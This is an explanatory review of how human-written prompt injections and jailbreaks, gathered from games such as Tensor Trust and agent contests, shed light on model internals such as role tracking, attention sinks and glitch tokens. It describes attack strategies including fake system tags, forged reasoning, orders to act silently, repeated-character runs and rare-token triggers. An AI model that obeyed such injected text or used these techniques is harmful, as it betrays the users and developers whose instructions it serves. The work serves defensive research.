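# Human-written attacks on language models as probes of their internal mechanisms

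## Prompt attacks, model internals and how a mechanism is tested

A prompt attack is text that makes a language model do something its developer trained it not to do, or something a more trusted party told it not to do. People write these attacks largely by trial and error, and the successful ones fall into recognisable kinds, such as fake message boundaries, orders to disregard earlier instructions, role-play, forged reasoning and strange tokens. Interpretability researchers, who study the computation inside neural networks, have begun to ask why these attacks work.

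*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game in which players wrote instructions telling OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to say "access granted" only when it received a secret code. Other players tried to make it say those two words without the code. One attack opens with a line that looks like a marker for the end of outdated instructions. The attacker then claims that someone has reprogrammed the model, and tells a spy story in which the model guards a laboratory and humanity dies unless it lets the hero in by saying the words.

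Several mechanisms inside the model could explain why such a text works. The fake marker may cause the model to process the defender's instructions as part of a conversation that has ended. The talk of reprogramming may draw attention away from the old instructions, or the story may make the two words a natural way to continue. Or perhaps any long text in that position would have diluted the defence. The model's output is the same in each case, so the output alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

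### Injections and jailbreaks

The attack on the laboratory guard is a prompt injection, which is text from a less trusted source that gets a model to act against the instructions of a more trusted one. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse, such as one for bomb-making instructions. People often use the terms interchangeably, but the software developer Willison (2024) argues in a blog post that they are different.

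Researchers also disagree about the boundary between jailbreaking and prompt injection. *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025) treats jailbreaking as one category of prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, argue that the two overlap but neither contains the other, and they give persuasive examples. An attacker who makes a shop's support bot recommend a competitor breaks the shop's rules but no safety rule. If the attacker instead gets forbidden content out of a model with no system prompt, there was no instruction to override.

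The distinction affects where to look for a mechanism. In a jailbreak, the text conflicts with dispositions that training has stored in the model's weights, so explaining it probably means explaining how the model detects harm and begins a refusal. In an injection, two pieces of text in the same input conflict, so the obvious candidate is whatever mechanism tracks who wrote each one. Still, a strategy written for injection can also work as a jailbreak. Toyer and colleagues adapted three attacks from the game to request a joke about Kim Jong Un, which ChatGPT, Claude and Bard all declined to tell when asked directly. One attack reliably got the joke from all three chatbots, while the other two did no better than an irrelevant paragraph about a bicycle.

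A prompt injection can reach a model directly, in the user's own message, or indirectly, in material that the model reads on someone's behalf. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in their CV for the model to approve it.

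### One stream of tokens

A language model receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments, and computes a probability for each possible next token. As David C points out, it makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions. A database, by contrast, can keep a query separate from the values that fill it, so programmers can reliably prevent an older attack called SQL injection.

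By convention, developers instead use a chat template, which joins the system prompt, the user's message, any documents and the earlier replies into one sequence before the text reaches the model. The template marks where each stretch begins and ends with special markers called role tags. The role is the labelled source of the stretch: system, user, assistant, the model's own reasoning, or tool output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces the practice to a formatting trick. Early models, given a question, might continue with another question, so users typed "User:" and "Assistant:" to make an answer the likelier continuation. Formal tags later replaced the typed labels, and developers gave them more and more functions. A user tag now marks text that needs a response and may be hostile. The reasoning tag marks the model's own working, which the model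 should trust and act on in the rest of its output. The tool tag marks text that the model should use as information but never obey as instructions.

The instruction hierarchy ranks these sources, with system instructions above user instructions and user instructions above text from tools. OpenAI describes its version in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, where each instruction has an authority level and the higher level prevails in a conflict. Certain safety rules outrank both users and developers. In the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) wants the model to obey users and developers unless an instruction falls into a category that calls for refusal or a safer partial answer. Damianakis and Psounis, who summarised several vendors' documents, put such hard rules in the top tier and give web pages, uploaded files and tool outputs no authority. They say that jailbreaks target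 the top tier and that injections violate the order of the tiers below it. The ranking is not standard across vendors, who differ, for instance, over how much authority the model's own earlier turns carry.

Role tags are tokens, and the same weights process the text on either side of them. A model follows the instruction hierarchy only as far as it has learned to. If it does so by tracking where each piece of text came from, its internal state must contain some trace of the source, which researchers can look for.

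### Reading and changing activations

For every token, at every layer, a model computes an activation, a vector that in real models usually holds thousands of numbers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, describe the computation as a running sum. Leaving out some rescaling steps, each layer does this:

$$h_{\ell} = h_{\ell-1} + \text{attention}_{\ell} + \text{MLP}_{\ell}$$

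Here $h$ is the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector separately. Attention moves information between tokens through many attention heads working in parallel. Each head compares the current token with itself and every earlier token, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to 1, and copies in information from those tokens in proportion to the weights. The model computes the first token of its reply from the vector at the last token of the prompt, so researchers often study that vector.

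A toy model with two numbers per activation can show the main methods. Suppose that on two prompts where the model resists an injection, the last token's activations are (6, 4) and (4, 6), with a mean of (5, 5). On two prompts where it complies, they are (0, 3) and (2, 1), with a mean of (1, 2). The difference of means is (4, 3), a vector of length 5 that points from compliance towards resistance. Dividing it by its length gives (0.8, 0.6).

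A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations, and the difference of means can serve as a crude probe. An activation's score is 0.8 times its first number plus 0.6 times its second. The resisting mean scores 7 and the complying mean scores 2. A new prompt with activation (2, 1) scores 2.2, which is closer to the complying mean's score, so the probe predicts compliance.

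Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations to see whether behaviour changes. For example, a researcher adds (4, 3) to (2, 1), giving (6, 4), which scores 7.2 along the direction of the added vector, and checks whether the model now resists. Ablation removes a component or direction to see what depends on it. Removing the 7.2 units along the same direction from (6, 4) leaves (0.24, −0.32), which scores zero. If the model then stops resisting, the resistance depended on that direction. The refusal direction, which appears in much of the work on jailbreaks, is found by subtracting the average activations for requests that a model answers from those for requests that it refuses.

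Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another to find which activations an effect depends on. The researcher picks a score, such as the probability of the forbidden words, and compares it with and without the replacement. Suppose the score is 0.9 under attack and falls to 0.2 when one layer's activations come from a run without the attack. The effect of the patch is the difference, 0.7, so that layer evidently carries much of the attack's influence.

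All these methods need access to the model's inner workings, which limits what outsiders can study. Ye and colleagues attacked OpenAI's closed GPT-5 models but ran their probes on models with downloadable weights, such as gpt-oss-20b.

### Why readable attacks are useful

Some attackers use an algorithm to write their attacks. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, one of the methods that *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* covers, uses a model's gradients to adjust a suffix step by step until a harmful answer becomes likely. The suffix is often gibberish. It proves that a weakness exists but gives little hint of where in the model to look for it.

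An attack written by a person usually suggests a hypothesis about how the model works. A fake delimiter suggests that the model locates message boundaries partly by their appearance, and forged reasoning suggests that it recognises its own reasoning by style. An order to ignore earlier instructions suggests that attention may shift from one part of the prompt to another, and a role-play jailbreak suggests that the fictional frame may keep a refusal from starting. Toyer and colleagues note that people also use outside knowledge when writing attacks, including knowledge of how a model's software splits text into tokens.

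Readability is the useful property here, and human authorship is only a rough guide to it. Some automatic methods also produce coherent prose. According to one of the game's players, GPT-4 wrote most of the spy story in the laboratory attack.

Readable attack text can also mislead researchers about what happens inside the model. An attack family is a group of attacks whose text uses the same recognisable strategy, but that strategy need not correspond to any one process in the model. Damianakis and Psounis sort injections into six classes, each named for a "subversion mechanism", but they classify the attack text and do not claim to have mapped any model's internal space. They also find that attacks usually combine several techniques, so an attack's success does not show which of them caused it or whether the attacker's theory of why it works was right.

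### Five tests for a proposed mechanism

An explanation of how a family of attacks works usually involves an internal variable, such as how strongly the model represents a passage as user text or how much attention the system prompt receives. Five tests help to distinguish a real mechanism from one that is merely plausible.

The readout test checks whether a probe can recover the variable from the activations. Researchers often report the result as an AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random attack above a random harmless input, where 0.5 is chance. A probe can score well without detecting the intended variable. In ordinary chats, the user tag and the style of user text always occur together, so a probe for "user" may learn only what questions look like. Ye and colleagues avoided this by training their role probes on identical web text wrapped in different tags. As a further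 check, Barez and colleagues recommend training the same kind of probe on random labels to see how much worse it does. Even a probe that passes these checks shows only that the information is present, and later layers may never use it.

The next test is whether the measured variable predicts attack success when the request is held fixed. Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wants, and it varies with the request. A probe could therefore appear to predict success by distinguishing mild requests from alarming ones. To avoid this, Ye and colleagues put a single command, to leak a file, inside 212 different wrappers and took their measurement on the command's tokens. For forged reasoning, they had another model rewrite each forgery to keep the argument but remove the style. These are good designs, but a wrapper might still raise both the measured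 variable and the success rate through separate mechanisms.

Closing that gap requires intervening on the variable and checking whether behaviour changes more than it does after a random change of equal size. The comparison is necessary because a large enough change in any direction can disrupt a model's behaviour. In the toy example, the vector (−3, 4) also has length 5, yet adding it to (2, 1) leaves the resistance score at exactly 2.2.

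*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) reports a fuller version of this test. The researchers took runs in which a model had complied with an injection and, one layer at a time, patched in its average activation from runs in which it had resisted. They patched at the last prompt token and counted how often the model switched to resisting. At the layer with the strongest effect, they also tried activations from benign prompts, activations from other compliant runs, and random noise of matched size, all of which had substantially smaller effects. The benign and compliant activations are the more demanding controls, because a random vector in thousands of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any particular direction and would be expected to do little.

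A variable that a probe can read can still fail a steering test. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines two directions that probes could read, one for whether a model declines to answer and one for whether its answer is correct. Pushing along the first direction changed how often the model declined. The effects of pushing along the second depended on the size of the push and hardly at all on its sign, as one would expect from generic disturbance. In the same work, a probe refitted at a slightly different point in the computation was just as accurate, but steering with it had half the effect.

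The fourth test is specificity, or whether the intervention affects this attack family in particular. Barez and colleagues score it by dividing the size of the effect on the target behaviour by the summed sizes of the effects on all the behaviours tested. Suppose an ablation cuts the success of fake-tag attacks by 40 percentage points, that of role-play attacks by 5, and ordinary instruction-following by 5. Its specificity is 40/50, or 0.8. The score depends heavily on which behaviours the researcher includes. If it is low because the ablation weakens every attack family but spares ordinary tasks, the ablation may have disabled a mechanism the attacks share. If ordinary tasks are weakened too, it may just have damaged the model.

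The last test of an explanation is whether it predicts something new, either an attack not used in building it or a repair that works. A failed repair is weak evidence against a mechanism, because models often have redundant pathways. Barez and colleagues warn that even a causally verified mechanism does not guarantee control over the behaviour. A successful repair also needs careful interpretation. Ye and colleagues distinguish between a model that resists an injection because it registers where the text came from and one that has memorised what attacks look like. Both will do well on familiar attacks, but only the first should resist attacks with new wording. The evidence so far favours memorisation, since human attackers who adapt to their target routinely reach success rates near 100 percent against models with near-perfect scores on safety benchmarks.

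## How people's attacks are collected and sorted into families

Most large collections of human-written attacks come from games and prize competitions, which log every attempt, including failures. Tensor Trust, the 2023 game behind the laboratory-guard attack, is the usual starting point. Its makers believed at the time it had produced the largest set of human-written attacks on instruction-following models.

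### Tensor Trust

The game simulates a bank. Each player guards an account with an opening instruction, a secret access code and a closing instruction. The game accepts a defence only if the model replies "access granted" to the correct code, so nobody can win by making the model refuse everyone. An attacker sees neither the instructions nor the code and submits a text of up to 500 tokens. The game places this text between the two instructions and sends all three to the model. If the reply is "access granted" and nothing more, the attacker takes a share of the money in the account. Otherwise the defender earns a small reward.

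Players found two ways to steal. A hijacking attack gets the model to say the words without receiving the code, while an extraction attack gets it to reveal the code, which the attacker then enters. Toyer and colleagues released 126,808 attacks (69,906 of them distinct) and 46,457 defences.

To find the strategies in this material, they took 3,912 distinct attacks that had probably succeeded and ran a topic-modelling algorithm, Latent Dirichlet Allocation, on them. The algorithm treats each text as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a set of tokens that tend to occur together. Its only input is the attack text, with no information about what happened inside the model. Ordinary word-splitting failed on attacks full of repeated symbols, so the researchers had to train their own tokenizer first. The algorithm produced 41 topics. The researchers read ten attacks from each, dropped the topics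 with no coherent strategy and merged similar ones by hand, which left 16 strategies. These are the main ones:

| Strategy | What the text does | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ask directly | Requests or orders the secret prompt or the words "access granted" | 374 |
| Repeated characters | Opens with the same characters many times over | 304 |
| Response prefix | Dictates how the reply must begin, then asks for the prompt | 221 |
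| End ambiguity | Implies that the preceding text was unclear or wrong | 193 |
| Update instructions | Adds new instructions or cancels old ones | 161 |
| Write code | Asks for code, pseudocode or a manual | 126 |
| Sentient door | Casts the model as a door with a new access code | 109 |
| "artisanlib" | Includes this rare token | 83 |

Toyer and colleagues rightly call the counts "very rough estimates". The 16 counts add up to 1,839, so more than half of the 3,912 attacks have no strategy on the list. The researchers also assigned an attack to a topic only if the topic's probability passed 0.5. Because an attack's topic probabilities sum to 1, it could hardly belong to two topics, although the researchers observed that players often combined strategies. The count of 22 for general role-play is probably too low for this reason. Even the example they print combines role-play with a long run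 of repeated characters at the start.

The game also provided an early test of whether message roles protect a model. In normal play, the opening instruction was a system message, while the attack and the closing instruction were user messages. Toyer and colleagues tried four other arrangements on 100 random samples from their benchmarks. GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted 25 percent of hijacking attacks in the normal arrangement and between 19 and 31 percent in the others. When only the attack was a system message, the model resisted 28 percent, so hijacking was no easier. Its resistance to extraction attacks ranged from 27 to 35 percent across all five arrangements. With so few samples, most of these differences could be noise.

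The rates are low partly because the benchmarks contain only attacks that had fooled at least two of three reference models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. The lack of difference between arrangements indicates that, for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a system message had about the same authority as a user message. An attack did not need to overcome a strong distinction between the two, so its success is weak evidence about how the same text would affect a newer model that has learned to rank its sources. GPT-4, for example, resisted 84 percent of the hijacking benchmark, compared with 18 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

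### Later collections

Later competitions moved from chatbots to agents, models that can act through tools such as email or a command line. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a month-long contest in spring 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break the rules of 44 simulated deployments, and over 62,000 attempts succeeded. One of the most common strategies was the system-prompt override, which wraps new rules in something that resembles a system tag. Its variants worked on every model and every target behaviour. Another common strategy, faux reasoning, imitates the model's deliberation to suggest that it has already approved the request. Attackers also announced that a new session had begun, with new facts about the user.

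The LLMail-Inject challenge, which ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025, simulated an email assistant. Participants wrote an email that the assistant would read while summarising an inbox or answering a question. They won if the assistant then sent a message its user had not asked for and no defence flagged the attack. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports 208,095 distinct prompts from 839 participants. Many read like normal office mail. In one successful email, the writer is in trouble with the boss and offers pizza and beer in return for a quick favour.

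The researchers sorted this collection in two unrelated ways. First, they clustered the prompts by the words they contain. The K-means algorithm produced 500 clusters, but it requires the number to be set in advance, so the figure reflects that setting as much as the data. HDBSCAN, which clusters only densely grouped prompts, found 198 clusters and left 92,615 prompts, or 45 percent, unassigned.

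For the second sorting, GPT-5.4 read successful attacks from the second phase in batches of ten and revised a running list of techniques. The final list had 12 families, including authority spoofing, forged summaries and imitated tool-call formatting. By then the organisers had blocked paraphrases of first-phase attacks and stripped out special tokens, which the top teams had often used. The 12 families therefore describe attacks that still worked after those changes, and Abdelnabi and colleagues doubt that the list is complete. Even so, GPT-5.4 was able to use it to write 500 new attacks, of which 90 succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 against GPT-5.2.

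*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 271,588 attempts by 464 people against 13 models. A language model tagged each submission with up to eight strategies, producing over 150,000 descriptions. K-means grouped these into nearly 1,000 clusters, which language models then summarised and condensed. The researchers checked the result by hand and settled on 27 strategies. The average attempt uses about four.

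The rules of this contest clearly influenced the families. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final answer gave no hint of it, and 44 percent of attempts include an order to act silently. Similarly, one strategy in Tensor Trust is to type a phrase such as "correct access code", which makes sense only in a game with access codes.

Success rates for the 27 strategies range from 1.6 percent for emotional manipulation to 4.3 percent for forged reasoning, and most are within one percentage point of the overall rate of 3.2 percent. The range is narrow partly because a successful attempt counts as a success for every strategy it is tagged with, including any that contributed nothing.

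Damianakis and Psounis built PIAtlas, the taxonomy they published in October 2026, by asking which parts of an injection an attacker can change while the request stays the same, rather than by clustering attacks. They found six: the instruction itself, its apparent source, its legibility, the reason it gives for complying, the situation it describes and the form of response it demands. Each part is a class in the taxonomy, and the six classes contain 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques.

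A language model applied the scheme to 8,663 attack templates from a merged corpus of 444,498 attacks and quoted the words it based each label on. The first author labelled the classes of 300 of these templates without seeing the model's labels. The two sets of labels agreed at 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement, so the classes seem consistent enough to use. Damianakis and Psounis base the classes on six decisions that a model supposedly makes about an instruction, and present these decisions as a simplified account of its behaviour.

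### Why a family of texts need not share a mechanism

Most attacks mix strategies, so a family label usually describes only part of the text. In the benchmarks that Damianakis and Psounis labelled, the median template combines two classes and three techniques, and over a third of the templates both manipulate the instruction and disguise its source. If a researcher records activations on these attacks and finds that an internal variable has shifted, the false source or the manipulated instruction may have caused the shift. The researcher would need to vary them one at a time to find out which.

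Taxonomies also group the same attacks differently. Dziemian and colleagues count forged reasoning, fake delimiters, fake conversation turns and fake system prompts as four strategies, whereas PIAtlas puts them all in one class based on the text's apparent source. The single class matches the model's mechanism better if models identify the source of a text through one internal variable, but it combines two mechanisms if they recognise their own reasoning in some other way.

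Sorting can also wrongly separate attacks that work the same way. The Tensor Trust table lists repeated characters and claims of ambiguity in separate rows, yet Toyer and colleagues suspect that both lead the model to disregard the opening instruction. Damianakis and Psounis say they would merge two classes if models turned out to handle both in one decision. Finding that out would take evidence such as comparisons of activations, because the wording of the attacks can't show it.

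Clustering by computer does not avoid the problem, because the result depends heavily on the method. Damianakis and Psounis used encoder models to convert 4,663 templates into embeddings, vectors that lie close together when the texts are similar, and then clustered the vectors. With K-means fixed at 33 clusters, agreement with their own technique labels ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 depending on the encoder, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. The best result came from an encoder instructed to represent how a prompt is built and ignore what it asks for. HDBSCAN found 2, 4 or 16 clusters in the same templates, depending on the encoder.

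Even the best clustering rarely grouped attacks from different benchmarks together. Two templates that used the same techniques but came from different benchmarks shared a cluster only 0.3 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for random pairs. The wording habits of each benchmark's makers apparently influenced the clusters more than the techniques did.

A family's size is also a poor guide to its importance, since players copy what works. Tensor Trust let players read every attack on their own accounts, and strategies came in waves, starting with direct requests, then the sentient door, then "artisanlib". The selection of attacks for the topic model made reused texts even more prominent in the strategy counts, because a hijacking attack qualified only if it had beaten at least one account and been used on more than one.

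*What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured the copying in 563,349 attack records from the game. It compared each attack that a player received with up to five others that were circulating among similar players at the time but never reached that player. Within a week, players reused 10.0 percent of the attacks that had broken their defence and 0.03 percent of the comparison attacks. Texts that the attacker had received before first using them made up 8.9 percent of attacks but 23.2 percent of successful hijacks.

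The records show only the order of events, not where a player learned a text, which might have been in a chat group. But players almost never used an attacker's other texts that the attacker had not sent them, so contact with the attacker probably doesn't explain most of the reuse.

The scoring affected which attacks players copied. Sometimes the model said "access granted" and then kept talking, which the game counted as a failure. Most of these attacks had evidently got past the defence, since a reader who did not know the study's purpose judged that 69 percent of the replies granted access outright. Yet players reused only 1.0 percent of them. The game favoured attacks that produced exactly those two words, so features that helped stop the model from adding more may have spread even if they did nothing to defeat the defence.

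A pattern that looks general can also come from a few prolific writers. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, the 50 most active participants made about 88 percent of the attempts. The researchers looked for templates that worked across scenarios with minimal changes and found five clusters. The largest contains 63 successful attacks, all written by one person, that frame the conversation as a simulation with a control panel. They span 21 scenarios and nine models, which is good evidence that the template works widely, but they are not 63 independent discoveries of a weakness.

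A random sample of attacks from such a log will therefore overrepresent popular texts and busy authors. Keeping one text from each group of near-copies helps, but someone must still decide how similar two texts must be to count as near-copies. When Chen and colleagues raised their similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, the number of families in the same game rose from 98,695 to 163,976.

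## Repeated characters and rare tokens

Two of the strategies that players used in Tensor Trust, repeated characters and the rare token "artisanlib", have no meaning that could persuade a model to comply, so they probably worked because of how models process tokens. Researchers have since found that repeated and rare tokens trigger faults in open models. It is less clear that these faults explain why the attacks worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

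According to Toyer and colleagues, players used repetition to make the model treat the defender's opening instruction as unrelated to what followed. Some had tried paragraphs of random text, and others had imitated the marker that opens a message, but most settled on blocks of repeated characters, such as lines of square brackets. A Twitter user had already shown that GPT-3.5 Turbo began to write random web text when asked to repeat a letter. As far as Toyer and colleagues knew, the players were the first to use this behavior for prompt injection.

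Nasr and colleagues found a more serious version of the failure in 2023. When they told ChatGPT to repeat a single word, it eventually stopped repeating the word and produced text it had memorised from its training data. They could offer only an intuitive explanation for this.

### Attention sinks

Research on attention sinks gave a more detailed explanation. An attention sink is a token that receives far more attention than its information content would justify. In most language models, many attention heads put a large part of their weight on the first token of almost every prompt, whatever that token is. It is often just a marker for the beginning of the sequence. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token often gets the highest weight in 98 percent of heads.

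The usual explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to 1. A head that attends to earlier mentions of a name, for example, will often have none to attend to, but its weight still has to go somewhere. The first token is always available and carries little information, so it can take that weight without adding much to the head's output.

Sinks are also visible in the activations. From an early layer onwards, the first token's activation vector is much longer than those of other tokens, and this length is associated with the attention the token receives in later layers.

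### How a run of one token imitates a first token

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, noticed that long runs of a repeated word share two properties with the first token. In the middle layers of LLaMa-2, a repeated "the" attracts about as much attention as the first token of an ordinary sentence, and its activation vector grows with each repetition until it is about as long as the beginning marker's. They then traced how the first token acquires these properties.

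The process starts in the first attention layer. In LLaMa-2, the heads in this layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one, so for most tokens their output mixes information from other tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so the heads can only copy its own information. The two kinds of output are so different that a single neuron in the same layer's MLP separates them perfectly. In effect, the layer marks any token that appears to have no other tokens before it.

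In the next layer, two neurons respond to this mark and add very large values to the token's residual stream. Yona and colleagues call them sink neurons. Heads in later layers then attend to the amplified token.

A long run of one token makes the marking step fail. Near the end of the run, almost every token the current one can attend to is identical to it, and the average of identical vectors is that same vector. The first layer's output is therefore nearly what it would be for a token on its own, so the sink neurons activate and the repeated tokens also become sinks.

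Yona and colleagues support this with a theorem. If a fixed prefix is followed by *n* copies of one token, then as *n* grows, the model's representation of the last copy converges to the representation it would compute for that token alone.

A small example shows why the prefix loses its influence. Attention weights come from the softmax function, which exponentiates each token's score and divides by the total. Suppose that the prefix has 10 tokens and that, after exponentiation, each scores 7 while each repeated token scores 1. The prefix as a whole then receives this share of the attention:

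$$\text{prefix share} = \frac{10 \times 7}{10 \times 7 + n \times 1} = \frac{70}{70 + n}$$

The prefix's share of the head's attention is 70 percent after 30 copies, 12 percent after 500 and less than 2 percent after 4,000. Each prefix token still gets seven times as much attention as each copy, but the copies get most of the total once there are enough of them. After 4,000 copies, more than 98 percent of the head's output is the repeated token's own information, compared with the 100 percent it would be for a token with nothing before it.

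The proof makes this precise. Just after the attention step of a one-layer model, the distance between the two representations is at most

$$\frac{2\,r\,k\,e^{\delta}}{n}$$

where *k* is the number of prefix tokens, *r* is the length of the longest value vector (the information a head copies from a token) and *δ* is a constant that limits how unevenly the head can spread its attention. Doubling the run halves the bound, and doubling the prefix doubles it. Later layers can magnify a small difference only by a limited factor, so the difference still shrinks to zero in a model with many layers.

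The theorem describes a limit and does not give the number of repetitions a real model needs. In LLaMa-2, 500 copies of a word such as "cat" after a short prefix were enough to bring the first attention layer's output close to its output for the word alone. Yona and colleagues needed about 450 repetitions to produce a full sink in LLaMa-1, 1,000 in LLaMa-2, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B.

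### Evidence for the circuit

To find the sink neurons, the researchers listed the neurons that added most to the beginning marker's activation and set their outputs to zero. In all four models, zeroing one or two neurons greatly shortened the activation vectors of both the first token and the repeated tokens. This is good evidence that the same neurons amplify both. But the researchers measured the length of the vectors, so the experiment does not show that the sinks make the model stop repeating and write something else.

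Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested the first step more directly, in five models. They took ordinary passages of 64 tokens and forced the sixteenth token to attend only to itself, as a first token must. They counted the heads in which this token received, on average, more than 0.3 of the attention from itself and later tokens. In Llama 2 7B the share of such heads rose from under 1 percent to 84 percent, and in Qwen2 7B from zero to 51 percent. The effect was much weaker in Mistral 7B, where the share rose from 4 to 15 percent. Intervening in the first three layers alone produced at least 90 percent of the full effect, while intervening in middle or late layers had almost no effect.

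The researchers also gave a later token's position code to the first token's key, the vector that other tokens' queries are compared with. This did not substantially weaken the sink in any of the models, which fits the idea that a model detects that a token is alone rather than looking up its position number.

Kiya and colleagues also tested runs of identical tokens with no beginning marker. In Llama 3.2 3B, every token in the run had a huge activation, even though attention was spread across the whole run. When they inserted a different token, the effect faded at the positions after it. They conclude that the effect depends on whether a head's output contains only one kind of value vector. This can happen when a token attends only to itself or when all the tokens it attends to are the same.

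This version of the explanation is more general than the original because it does not depend on heads that prefer other tokens, which Yona and colleagues found only in LLaMa-2. Still, the repetition results were clear in only three of the five models. In Mistral 7B and Pythia 1B, they were weaker and depended on which tokens the researchers used.

The original account also predicts that some sequences without repeated tokens will have the same effect as repetition. In LLaMa-2, different heads in the first layer do the marking for different groups of tokens. If a head cannot distinguish between tokens in its group, it should respond to two different ones as it would to a repetition. Yona and colleagues tested pairs of unrelated words and word fragments from the same group. The second token of each pair had a far longer activation vector than a normal token, even though it was not a repetition.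 They call this a cluster attack and point out that a filter for repeated words would miss it. They did not measure how often it makes a model leak training data, so the prediction held for activations but remains largely untested for behaviour.

Their repair uses the same circuit. It copies a sink neuron's value at the second token, where the value is normally low, to every later token. The first token remains a sink, which the model needs to write fluently, but no other token can become one. They give example outputs as evidence that this stops the failure, but don't report how often it works.

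The researchers checked for side effects on five standard benchmarks and called the changes negligible. That seems right for LLaMa-2, whose score changes ranged from −0.18 to +0.97 points. LLaMa-1 lost 1.83 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and was otherwise almost unchanged. Mistral's scores fell by 0.48 to 1.11 points. These losses are small, but they may reflect a real decline in performance because they occurred on all five benchmarks.

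Sinks do not explain every problem with repetition. Even in LLaMa-2, repeating "dust" or "another" creates no sink. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) examines why models miscount lists of identical words. In five models, attention was spread over these lists almost exactly as widely as in a condition where they counted correctly, so the miscounting could not be caused by attention collapsing onto a few positions. *When More Becomes Less* (2026), which studies how repetition affects how well models retrieve information, notes a resemblance to attention sinks but does not claim the same mechanism.

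Results from the Pythia models are another reason for caution. Yona and colleagues report that Pythia 12B, given 50 repetitions of "as", began explaining 3D printing in words close to those of a web page in its training data. They did not look for sink neurons in that model. Kiya and colleagues found that repetition produced hardly any sink in the much smaller Pythia 1B, so the larger model may have failed for some other reason.

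### Tokens that a model has hardly seen

The players took "artisanlib" from a list of tokens that models fail to repeat. In 2023, Rumbelow and Watkins described on the forum LessWrong a set of tokens, the best known being "SolidGoldMagikarp", that made GPT models behave strangely. The usual test was to ask a model to repeat a token, and for these it would produce a different word or nonsense. Martin Fell then searched for such tokens in newer models and found that GPT-3.5 Turbo could not repeat several, including "artisanlib". Toyer and colleagues found that adding it to an attack often made the model ignore the defender's instructions that came before or after it.

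Glitch tokens are tokens in a model's vocabulary that the model has barely encountered in training. Land and Bartolo (2024) explain how they arise in *Fishing for Magikarp*. Developers usually build the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, before they train the model, and often on different and smaller data. The standard method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges neighbouring pairs that occur often. A username that appears thousands of times on a website in the tokenizer's data can therefore become a single token. If the developers then leave that website out of the model's training data, the token stays in the vocabulary but the model learns almost nothing about it.

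A single document can add glitch tokens to a model's vocabulary. Land and Bartolo traced several long tokens in the coding model StarCoder2 to one file that illustrates how long a Java variable name can be. Other glitch tokens are left over from merging shorter tokens into longer ones. GPT-2's vocabulary includes the username "TheNitromeFan" and also "TheNitrome", an intermediate step in building it. When the full name appears in a text, the tokenizer uses the longer token, so the shorter one rarely appears in the model's input.

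Comparisons between models support this explanation. "SolidGoldMagikarp" is a confirmed glitch token in GPT-J, which used GPT-2's tokenizer but had different training data, and is not a confirmed one in GPT-2 itself. GPT-NeoX, whose developers used the same dataset for the tokenizer and the model, had 10 confirmed glitch tokens among its 993 most suspicious tokens, compared with 200 of 999 in GPT-J.

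A model's weights show which tokens rarely appeared in its training data. Each token has an input embedding, the vector that the model looks up when the token appears. In many models, training adjusts this vector when the token occurs in the text, and weight decay shrinks it slightly at every step. If the token never occurs, its vector only shrinks. If each step removes one ten-thousandth of the vector's length, less than 1 percent is left after 50,000 steps. Land and Bartolo therefore look for unusually short input embeddings.

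The method is different for models that use the same vectors for input and output. Each training step trains the model to make the correct next token more likely and all others less likely, which pushes the vectors of tokens that are never correct in roughly the same direction. Land and Bartolo average the vectors of tokens known to be unused and measure how closely every other token's vector points in the same direction as this average.

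Land and Bartolo then test the most suspicious 2 percent of the vocabulary with prompts that would make a normal token very likely as the next word. If the token's probability never reaches 1 percent, they count it as confirmed. They could check their method thoroughly on the open model OLMo, because its developers could provide training data statistics. The suspicion scores closely followed how often each token had occurred in training. When Land and Bartolo tested the whole vocabulary, they confirmed 191 tokens, 175 of which were in the top 2 percent.

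The researchers could not inspect GPT-3.5's weights, but they used open models with the same tokenizer to list candidate under-trained tokens. Every OpenAI model older than GPT-4o mishandled many of these tokens. Some gave a wrong string and then could not tell it apart from the original, while others started repeating themselves. Under-training is therefore the likely reason GPT-3.5 could not repeat "artisanlib", although only OpenAI could confirm this from the weights or the training data.

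### What glitch tokens do inside a model

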